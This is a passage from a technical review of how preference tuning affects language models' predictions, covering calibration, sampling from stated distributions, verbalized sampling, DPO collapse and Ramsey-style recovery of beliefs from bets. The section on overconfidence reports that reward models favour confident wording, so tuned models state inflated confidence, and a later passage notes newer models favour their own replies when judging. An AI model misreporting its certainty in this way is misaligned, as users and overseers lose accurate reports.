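The result reversed in simpler settings. Tuned models won about four times as often as base models at predicting choices in single-round games, and about twice as often for choices between two lotteries. In the single-round games, both the tuned models' predictions and people's choices tended to be closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes predictions towards what people should do. This improves predictions when people do behave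 that way, but worsens them when people retaliate, return favours or react to a long history. Such an error is worse than uniform sharpening for someone trying to recover predictions, because it varies with the subject.

### Does acting well require predicting badly?

*Predicting vs. Acting* argues that some loss of predictive ability is unavoidable. To write several hundred tokens towards a goal, a model must be able to rely on its own later choices. If the next step can lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 4, a model that chooses the step gets 10, while one that flips a coin averages 7. Over a long reply, such losses add up, and one incoherent token can spoil everything after it. A good agent should therefore remove uncertainty about its own future, which conflicts with a predictor's need to preserve the real uncertainty in other people's text.

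Evidence suggests that tuned models make their own future text predictable. The researchers drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and found that tuned models reused long passages, often in the same order, like the headings of an outline. The most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the replies on average. Base models' replies shared far less text, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling to make them about as varied in wording overall as the tuned models' replies. A simple linear predictor that read a tuned model's internal activations also guessed the tokens one to three places beyond the next one more accurately than the same method did for a base model.

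This supports the claim about the model's own text, but the conclusion is about text by other people. A chess player can open every game with the king's pawn and still know how often other players do. In principle, a language model could follow a narrow policy when it writes a reply and still predict a wide distribution of continuations when it reads a diary, since the context usually shows which task it is doing. *Predicting vs. Acting* limits its claim to models of fixed capacity, where the two skills would compete for the same weights.

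If limited capacity were the cause, larger models should lose less, but the evidence for this is mixed. On LAMBADA, the loss in accuracy shrank from 12 points at 7B to one point at 70B, yet tuning raised the number of wrong guesses by 31% at 7B and by 40% at 70B. Shapira and colleagues also report that the base models' advantage grew with size. In single-round games, they found that the tuned models predicted people better than the base models did, which is further evidence against a general trade-off.

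A simpler explanation is that preference tuning does not reward the model for predicting human text, so the skill decays. Separating the two explanations would require rewarding a model for both predicting and acting during tuning, then checking whether performance on either still declines. Without that experiment, the evidence shows that current tuning often harms prediction, but it does not show that training a model to act must do so.

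Combining a base model with a tuned one avoids the problem. Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidates for a user's next turn and an instruction-tuned model pick one without editing it. These model pairs gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. But this method requires the base model, so it does not help someone who has only the tuned one.

### How often does tuning change the favourite token?

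Some evidence suggests that tuning changes little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2's 7B chat model answer 1,000 requests, always writing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and text so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

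The tokens that changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank later in the reply. In one example, the base model could produce the right answer once the text began "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a way of writing and the knowledge comes from the base model.

These results are compatible with the rise in perplexity, because two models can share a most likely answer and still give it very different probabilities. If the base model gives "Canberra" 0.40 and "Sydney" 0.35 and the tuned model gives them 0.98 and 0.01, "Canberra" is the most likely answer in both, but the tuned model has lost nearly all of the uncertainty. Raising probabilities to a positive power, as the formula for the best policy often does, never changes which answer is most likely.

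Small differences at each token also add up. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, independent of the others, they would agree on every token in only 8% of ten-token stretches. Agreement is not independent in practice, but the example shows how two models can share most of their choices and still write different replies. A stylistic word early in a reply can also determine its content, since a reply that starts with "sorry" will probably be a refusal.

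The test also ran in only one direction, with the chat model writing the text. It shows that a base model can predict a tuned model's writing, but not whether a tuned model can predict a person's. *Predicting vs. Acting* compared both directions with its linear predictor and found that base models' activations were better at predicting tuned models' text than tuned models' activations were at predicting base models' text. We would expect this if tuned models write a narrow range of the text that base models can already predict.

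### Hidden or erased?

A tuned model that predicts badly may have lost the information it needs, or it may still have that information but not use it in its answers. The information is hidden if a different prompt or a small repair brings it out, and erased if the model has to learn it again. Dierking and colleagues' experiments on one-sided training are a useful test because the researchers knew what the model could do before that training.

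For each of six cultural values, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 towards each side, making twelve models. They then asked each model to answer questions from a stated side (steering), and separately to say which of two answers expressed that side (recognition). A question counted as a success only if the model got it right for both sides. The table gives the averages on questions outside the training set.

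| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Steering | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the models chose the trained side even when the prompt requested the other. A narrow default doesn't always stop a model from following such requests. When the researchers applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, the model almost always chose the trained side by default, at every KL penalty strength they tried. But steering and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% only with the weakest.

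Dierking and colleagues infer that the models mostly failed to identify the right answer, rather than identifying it and refusing to give it. The scoring makes this hard to establish, because a model that always picks the trained answer gets zero for recognition even if it can tell the two sides apart. The recognition and steering prompts were also nearly identical apart from the task, and the models answered both with a letter, so a strong tendency to choose one option could have lowered both scores.

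The models' free-text answers suggest that much of the information was hidden. Near the end of the one-sided training, steering worked on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. But when the same models had to argue for the untrained side in their own words, an AI judge gave them an average of 4.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. This was down from 6.3 before training, but the models could still tell which side the prompt meant.

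The recovery is weaker evidence. Scores rose above 90% after a few updates, even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of both rounds of training. Steering also recovered, although recognition training included no steering prompts. Such a fast and broad recovery would be surprising if the models had to learn the values from nothing. However, the researchers note that recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so skill at one may carry over to the other.

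Recognition also ended higher than it began, at 94% compared with 76%, so the training must have taught the models something new, if only how to answer this kind of question. The effect was larger when the experiment was repeated with survey questions that divide political or religious groups. The models recognised both groups' answers on 13% to 14% of questions before any training, and on 64% to 78% after recognition training. Most of that ability had never been visible in their answers, so it can't accurately be described as restored.

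A useful control would be to give the original model the same recognition training and compare how quickly the two models learn. Training on one value and testing on another would also help, because the correct answers used in training would then give no information about the test.

Tuning probably hid the information about these values rather than erasing it, but this doesn't show that it preserved the whole set of predictions. A model could perfectly distinguish an individualist answer from a collectivist one without being able to estimate whether 30% or 70% of people hold the individualist view.

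### A nearly perfect ranking and broken text

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose hidden information is easier to identify, because the repair needed no further training. They trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample broke down into repetitions of "textt", a token to which the base model had assigned an extremely low probability. This token received 89% of the probability that training took away from other tokens.

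The loss function explains how both can happen. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, and for two responses the training penalty is

penalty = ln(1 + exp(−k × (score of better response − score of worse response)))

where k is a fixed number that sets the scale. Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose the better response scores −1 and the worse one −3. If training lowers both by 20, to −21 and −23, the difference is still 2 and the penalty does not change. But the typical probability of a token in the better response has fallen from 0.37 to less than one in a billion, and that probability has to go somewhere.

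Li and colleagues found that training had added nearly the same shift to the model's final activations at every position, for good and bad responses alike. In four models that collapsed, this shift lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 units per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. Fourteen of the 17 base models they trained with this loss collapsed. Models trained with standard DPO did not, even with three times as much training, because DPO stops pushing the scores apart at a much smaller gap. This is therefore an extreme case, and most tuned models write fluently.

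It still shows why a learned ranking is weak evidence about a base model's predictions, since the ranking comes from the labels. On UltraFeedback, a general set of compared replies, the Llama 2 base model ranked only 60% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The tuned version that ranked best reached 76%, but 80% of its samples were degenerate. Across 17 tuned versions, the better a model ranked replies, the less often an independent reward model scored its writing above the base model's. A high ranking score shows that the model has learned which replies raters prefer, not which replies people are likely to write. The LAMBADA game is better evidence, because tuning didn't train the models to rank the last words of stories.

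Li and colleagues repaired the driving model by subtracting half of the shared shift's effect on the token scores while the model was writing. The share of degenerate samples fell from 100% to 0%, so training had not erased the model's ability to write normal text. This isn't behavioural extraction, because they needed the activations of both the base and the trained model to measure the shift.

The repaired model wrote fluent text but had not recovered the base model's predictions. The best responses regained about 8.7 of the roughly 11 units of log-probability per token they had lost, but the worse ones still averaged −39, which is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ for a typical token. No sensible predictor of text would assign readable sentences such low probabilities, so the repaired model's probabilities still mostly reflected what its training had penalised.

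## Can a model describe a distribution that it cannot sample from?

Sampling and scoring both depend on a tuned model's distribution over words, which training has distorted. A user can also ask the model to write the probabilities down. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and sent the request 200 times at temperature 1. The model wrote A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it wrote B every time. Yet when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

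They measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

distance = ½ × Σ |probability in one distribution − probability in the other|

For a model that always writes A, the distance from the 70/30 target is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

### Ten ways to ask for a coin flip

Jang and colleagues tried ten kinds of request on five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 split, an even spread over five options, and two uneven spreads. The table gives the average distance from the target.

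| Request to GPT-4o | Distance |
|---|---|
| One draw, no help | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's past frequencies | 0.47 |
| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, with the past frequencies attributed to "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One draw, with a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 example draws | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
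| One draw, using a random-number algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| The probabilities in one reply | 0.03 |

None of the corrections to single draws worked reliably. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with the fair coin, where the distance fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The warning about mode collapse reduced the distance on the 70/30 target from 0.30 to 0.13 but increased it on both uneven five-way targets.

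The algorithm shows why reasoning doesn't solve the problem. For the 70/30 target, the model had to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then write A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly in every reply. But its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always wrote A.

Raising the temperature wouldn't help either. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o's odds for A over B were about 2.5 million to 1. Turning those odds into 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

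The list of 20 draws did well because it is another way of describing the distribution. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o put the items in nearly the same order in every list, and that it tended to alternate heads and tails for the fair coin. When they asked for a list of one, the error returned in full.

Newer models show the same gap. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on the five targets. Single draws missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of the 25 cases, while lists were never off by more than 0.05. The size of the failure varies a lot between models. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 47 every time, whereas GPT-5.4's most common number appeared in only 11% of its answers.

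Post-training makes single draws worse. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families had an average distance of about 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for their post-trained versions. The base models got a different prompt, with worked examples, so Jang and colleagues also ran a test that kept the prompt fixed and added a growing share of the post-training weight changes to the Qwen2.5 base model. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and to 0.52 with the changes scaled up by a quarter.

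The ability to describe a distribution seems to predate post-training. The Llama 3.1 8B base model's lists were within 0.17 of every target, and the post-trained model's were within 0.10. Post-training slightly improved the model's descriptions but made its draws worse.

All five targets appeared in the prompt, however, so a model could describe them by copying. We can recover a model's own predictions from its descriptions only if they are accurate when the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

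### Opinions that the prompt leaves out

Public opinion is a good test because surveys supply the true distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how various groups of people answer multiple-choice questions. The questions came from American surveys, international surveys and a new survey about which of 235 books people would likely read. The researchers compared the real answers with three outputs: the token probabilities of the answer letters, a string of 30 simulated answers in one reply, and percentages that the model wrote out. They had no token probabilities for the Claude models. The table shows the average total variation distance.

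| Model | Written percentages | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, which is better than the raw token probabilities did. The written percentages were the most accurate estimate for every model. Temperature scaling corrected most of the distortion in the two OpenAI models' token probabilities, so those probabilities still contained much of the information about the group. It helped Llama little. Sampling error puts the simulated answers at a disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

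A distance of 0.23 is still a large error. Where Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess, the people were off by 0.250 and GPT-4 by 0.204. People are known to be poor judges of what other groups think. These averages also include prompts that supplied real results from the five most similar questions, so some of the accuracy came from the prompt. When the prompt only named the group, the models relied on stereotypes. They gave Democrats a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a book, but 12% of the Democrats surveyed gave that answer.

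Jang and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used one method in which they asked 100 simulated people for one answer each, and another in which they asked the model once for the distribution in the whole population. The simulated answers differed from the real results by 0.46, and the single description differed by 0.22. On the 25 questions that the model described worst, the description was still closer to the real results, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49.

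The researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, and in 57% of the pairs of person and question they tried, the answer never changed. Each answer might be a sensible best guess for that person, but combining best guesses doesn't reproduce the range of answers in a population. If 60% of every group agrees with a statement and the model answers "agree" for each simulated person, the simulated population shows 100% agreement.

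Jang and colleagues partly undid this without asking for a description, by varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the prompt introduced the person. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces, punctuation and the opening words helped little. For one open model, Qwen3-8B, the distance between the answers and the distribution the model described also fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the new answers were closer to that description than to an even spread. This suggests that a model's answers and descriptions draw partly on the same information. Cox and colleagues' results with paraphrased questions also suggest this.

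### Verbalized sampling, step by step

Zhang and colleagues turned description into a general method for getting varied output, which they call verbalized sampling. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee.
2. The model writes all five jokes and their probabilities in one reply, so it can avoid repeating itself.
3. If the user needs only one joke, a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
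4. If the user needs more than five, the program sends the request again, because very long lists lower the quality.

The prompt can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requiring every probability to be below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is one particular joke. They expect the most typical reply to a request for a distribution to be close to the distribution that the model learned in pretraining. This is the weak step in the argument, because a table of probabilities can look typical without being accurate.

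One test used the request "Name a US state". The frequency of each state's name in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents, served as a stand-in for the pretraining distribution. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered "California" 95% of the time and named only three states in 500 replies. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten replies, had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the web counts, and GPT-4.1's had 0.13. A list that names every state once has a divergence of 0.44, so the stated probabilities contain information that such a list does not.

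It is less clear that this information is the pretraining distribution. The web counts measure how often people write a name, not how they answer the question, and "Washington" ranks third, presumably because it is also the name of the capital. Web pages also mention populous states more often, so a model could do fairly well by guessing from population. Comparing the stated probabilities with a base model's answers to the same question would be a more direct test. The experiment covers one question and two models, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

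A wider test used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, and compared each answer's frequency in the outputs with its frequency in the web text. The average divergence was 14.4 for direct requests, 4.3 for plain lists and 3.5 for verbalized sampling. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for a list, and also asking for probabilities adds a little.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about the probabilities that models state. Models played people being persuaded to give money to charity, and the researchers compared the donations with those of real participants. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which averaged 0.39 when the model was asked directly for a reply. Choosing among five candidate replies in proportion to their stated probabilities reduced the gap to 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when the model decided how many candidates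 to write and the program ignored the probabilities. The two versions differ in more than their use of the probabilities, so the comparison can't isolate their effect, but it gives no sign that they helped.

Verbalized sampling works well as a way to restore variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models. The base model scored 45%. After DPO, the model scored 11% when asked directly and about 30% with verbalized sampling. But a model can produce varied answers without giving each one the right probability, which is also needed to recover its predictions.

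### When the written numbers are wrong too

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on standard probability distributions, such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. For five of six families, the model correctly named the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its draws were still far off. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%.

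On 100 targets, verbalized sampling reduced the median excess error only from 0.589 to 0.518. Excess error is the total variation distance minus what a perfect sampler would get by chance. The probabilities the model wrote were themselves wrong, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target. A model that can name a distribution may still be unable to give a usable forecast, because working out the probabilities is harder.

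Arabi and colleagues then trained the model to sample correctly. Judging each answer separately can't work, because both heads and tails are valid results of a coin flip. Giving a whole group of answers one shared score doesn't work either, since the training algorithm subtracts the group's average and nothing remains. Their solution draws 64 answers to the same prompt and rewards each one by

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other 63 answers)

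Suppose the target is 30% heads and the group contains 48 heads and 16 tails. Each heads gets 2 × (0.30 − 47/63) = −0.89, and each tails gets 2 × (0.70 − 15/63) = +0.92. Training therefore makes tails more likely until the shares match the target.

This reduced the median excess error to 0.376 on families of distributions absent from training. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, stayed at 58%. Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities reduced the error to 0.406 but lowered the MMLU score to 48%.

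In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on survey answers and on draws from an urn of coloured balls, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. They then removed the probabilities from the test prompts, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The excess error was still 56% to 69% lower than before training. This result matters most for recovering predictions because it suggests that a model can learn to sample from a distribution that nobody has stated. However, the test questions came from the same two sources as the training questions, so the model may have learned what survey answers usually look like. The method also changes the model and requires targets with known probabilities.

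### How sure is the model of its answer?

When a model states its confidence in an answer, it describes its own chance of being right, not the distribution of other people's opinions. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested such statements on five tuned models from 2023, using trivia, school science questions and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. One method asked for an answer and a probability. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the one the model rated most likely. Most of the models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so for comparison the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. The table gives the calibration error.

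| Model | Trivia, ten samples | Trivia, stated | Trivia, stated with four guesses | TruthfulQA, ten samples | TruthfulQA, stated | TruthfulQA, stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
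| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement between samples. Asking for four guesses helped most on TruthfulQA, perhaps because writing down a rival answer makes a popular misconception look less certain. Phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted into numbers using a survey, worked about as well as percentages. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not improve calibration.

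Stated probabilities have a smaller advantage when it comes to separating right answers from wrong ones. After the researchers rescaled both kinds of confidence with a fitted temperature, four of the five models had a better Brier score on trivia with ten samples than with a single stated probability. Claude 1, for example, scored 0.117 with samples and 0.160 with a stated probability. So on trivia, the advantage of stated probabilities came mostly from their scale, not from being more informative. On TruthfulQA, the stated probabilities had the better Brier score for all five models. When a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples, its samples indicate certainty, and only a stated probability can show doubt.

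The comparison was also slightly unfair to the Claude models' samples, because the researchers used the default settings, which for Claude removed the less likely tokens and so made the ten answers more alike.

All five models are now old, and later training could have made stated confidence either better or worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that newer models favour their own replies when judging answers. They measured a token probability rather than a written percentage, but the same bias may affect the percentages that newer models write.

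### The report is also a tuned output

The main objection to all these methods is that preference tuning shapes a written probability just as it shapes any other text. Leng and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour confident wording. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and, before tuning, states 60% confidence in half of its replies, 75% in three out of ten and 90% in the rest. If the reward is 0.05 higher for 75% than for 60%, and 0.10 higher for 90%, then the formula for the best policy at β = 0.05 gives a tuned model that states 90% in 53% of its replies and 60% in only 18%.

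Sharpening alone would do much less harm. If tuning only raised the starting probabilities to a power, the model would state 60% more often than before, and the stated probability would still be right. A written 60% carries its information in the wording, as the answer "Probably" does, so it can survive a collapse that ruins sampling. But a bias in the wording is hard to detect, because when a model states 90% every time, its output doesn't show that it would once have stated 60%.

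Earlier evidence shows that asking a model about probabilities gives different results from measuring them directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, gave six models the start of a sentence, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and recorded the probability each model assigned to the actual next word, "wings". They then put the same words in a question asking which word is likely to come next and recorded the probability of "wings" as the answer. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give "wings" the same probability both times.

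The probabilities measured directly differed from those obtained by asking the model a question, and the two agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Direct measurement was usually at least as accurate as questioning for predicting the right word or picking the better sentence. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

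Their result is a weaker objection to stated confidence than it first appears, because they never asked the models for a number, and the models were small or are now old. They also treated a model's next-word probabilities as the truth about its predictions, which makes sense for text. For facts, a tuned model's next-word probabilities are often badly calibrated, so a stated confidence that differs from them may be the better estimate. Stated confidence should be compared with the facts, or with the model's predictions before tuning.

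Tuning doesn't have to make reports worse, either. Suppose the training penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If the answer is right 60% of the time, the average penalty for stating 90% is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The average penalty for stating 60% is 0.24, the lowest possible, so the honest report is the best one. The objection therefore applies to rewards that depend on how an answer sounds.

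Researchers could test in several ways whether a tuned model's reports still express the predictions it made before tuning. They could ask it for probabilities of events that happened after its training data ends, so that it can't answer from memory. They could also compare its stated probabilities with the base model's token probabilities, question by question, on topics where the base model is calibrated. Close agreement, including on questions that both models get wrong, would be strong evidence that the predictions survived tuning. Researchers could also check whether the tuned model's decisions fit the probabilities it states.

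The most decisive test would control the probability that the model learns. Researchers could train a base model on invented records in which, say, it rains in a fictional town on 30% of days. They would then tune three copies, with rewards that favour confident wording, cautious wording or neither, and ask each copy for the chance of rain. If all three give about 30%, tuning has not distorted the reported probability. If the copies disagree, their answers partly reflect raters' preferences.

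## Can a predictive model be recovered from choices that are nearly certain?

Preference tuning can bias the probabilities a model writes down, just as it can bias any other text. Another way to find out what a model predicts is to offer it a series of bets and see where its choice changes. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, proposed this method for people in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. It doesn't require anyone to hesitate or name a number, so in principle it could work on a model that always gives the same answer to the same question.

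### The price at which a bet stops being attractive

Suppose Alice cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She would choose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow over 30 cents in cash, but she would choose 40 cents over the ticket. These two definite choices show that her probability of rain is between 30% and 40%.

Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives the general rule. We look for a good, a middling and a bad outcome such that the person is indifferent between two options: the middling outcome for certain, or a gamble that gives the good outcome if the event happens and the bad one if it doesn't. Then

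probability = (value of middling − value of bad) ÷ (value of good − value of bad)

The rule assumes that the person maximises expected value and that we already know how much each outcome is worth to them. Ramsey also had a way to find those values. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he first looked for neutral events, which the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in themselves. He used these to measure how much the person values each prospect, and then derived their degrees of belief. Elliott's later theorem, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, doesn't need neutral events.

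Attitudes to risk can also distort the result. Suppose Bob values money as Alice does and believes that a coin is fair, but hates gambling so much that he would pay only 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads. Ramsey's rule would put his probability of heads at 10%. Neth instead compares two tickets with the same prize. If Bob considers a draw from 100 numbered balls fair, and is indifferent between winning $1 on heads and winning $1 if one of the first 50 balls is drawn, his probability of heads is 50%. Both tickets are gambles, so his dislike of gambling doesn't favour either one.

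In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of the resulting numbers and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. This reading is convenient for language models because we can ask which probabilities fit a model's choices without settling whether it believes anything.

### From prices to repeated trials

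*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for artificial agents. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an experimenter can recover the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices, within a known error. The experimenter changes the agent's goal instead of offering money, and the agent always wants to achieve the goal it has. Both options in a choice therefore carry the same prize, as Bob's two tickets do.

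The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can repeat any step as often as it likes.
- The agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.
- For every goal up to some maximum length, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

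Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to achieve it at least 48% of the time. Unlike Ramsey's method, this assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it maximises expected utility or obeys any other rule of rationality.

Suppose the agent is a robot, and we want to know how likely a sticking door is to open when the robot pushes it. The extraction works as follows:

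1. Fix the number of pushes, n, and start with k = 0.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then push the door n times, in which case the door must open at most k times. Or it can step right and then push n times, in which case the door must open more than k times.
3. Record the robot's first step, which commits it to one of the two bets before it has touched the door.
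4. Increase k by one and repeat until the robot's first step changes from right to left. Call this value k*.
5. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½) ÷ n.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. The estimate uses only the robot's first steps, so nobody has to watch the door. Instead of trying every k, the experimenter can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes five questions to find the switch when n is 20.

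Let p be the true probability. For an estimate of k* ÷ n, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.35, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 91 pushes with a perfect agent and 910 with a failure rate of 0.9. Even an agent that mostly fails must therefore have an accurate model of its environment if its failure rate stays no higher than 0.9 on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

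### Twenty pushes on a sticking door

Suppose the door opens with probability 0.35 on each push and the robot pushes it 20 times. The number of openings then follows the binomial distribution, and the best robot picks whichever bet is more likely to win.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | More than 0 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.956 | More than 3 |
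| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | At most 8 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.053 | At most 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | At most 20 |

The best robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. An observer who sees only these bets can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.33 and 0.38. If the probability were lower, "at most 6" would already be the better bet, and if it were higher, "more than 7" would still be. The two estimates, (k* − ½) ÷ n and k* ÷ n, are 0.325 and 0.35. The general bound guarantees only an error below 0.11, so it is much looser than the range that can be inferred from a perfect robot's bets.

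For any one question, the robot's answer has an entropy of zero. Over all 21 questions, it bets "more than" 7 times and "at most" 14 times, so a randomly chosen answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits. As with the umbrella advice, the difference between the two entropies is the information that an answer carries about the question, usually called the mutual information between question and answer. The table compares four robots on the same 21 questions, with all figures in bits.

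| Robot | Average entropy within a question | Entropy over all questions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the better bet | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Makes each bet as often as it would win | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Flips a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always bets "at most k" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that makes each bet as often as it would win resembles a well-calibrated base model whose answers we sample. Suppose training sharpens its choices by raising their probabilities to a power. The more likely choice remains more likely, so the switch stays between 6 and 7, and the robot gradually turns into the one that always makes the better bet. Repeated sampling becomes useless, but this method becomes easier because it needs only one answer per question.

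By contrast, if the robot gives the same answer whatever the question, there is no switch to find. But a constant answer can be correct. If the door opens less than 3.4% of the time, "at most k" is the better bet for all 21 values of k. To check whether the robot is ignoring the question, we can ask it to bet on how often the door stays shut instead. A competent robot will now bet "more than k" almost every time, while a robot that ignores the question will keep betting "at most k".

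High mutual information doesn't guarantee that we can recover a probability. If a robot bets "more than k" whenever k is even, the mutual information between k and its bet is almost 1 bit, the highest possible for two answers. But its choices alternate as k increases, so they don't point to any probability. We can recover a probability only if some probability would explain how the answers change with the question.

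### When the agent chooses at random

A language model usually samples its answers, so the assumption of a deterministic policy doesn't fit it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption. The experimenter asks the same questions but records how often the agent makes each bet, and looks for the value of k at which "at most k" becomes the more frequent choice. If x is the last value before that, the estimate is x ÷ n, and

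|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ (3n) + 1 ÷ n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ))

With 20 pushes, p = 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.2, this guarantees an error below 0.24. For a deterministic agent, Richens and colleagues' bound gives 0.12.

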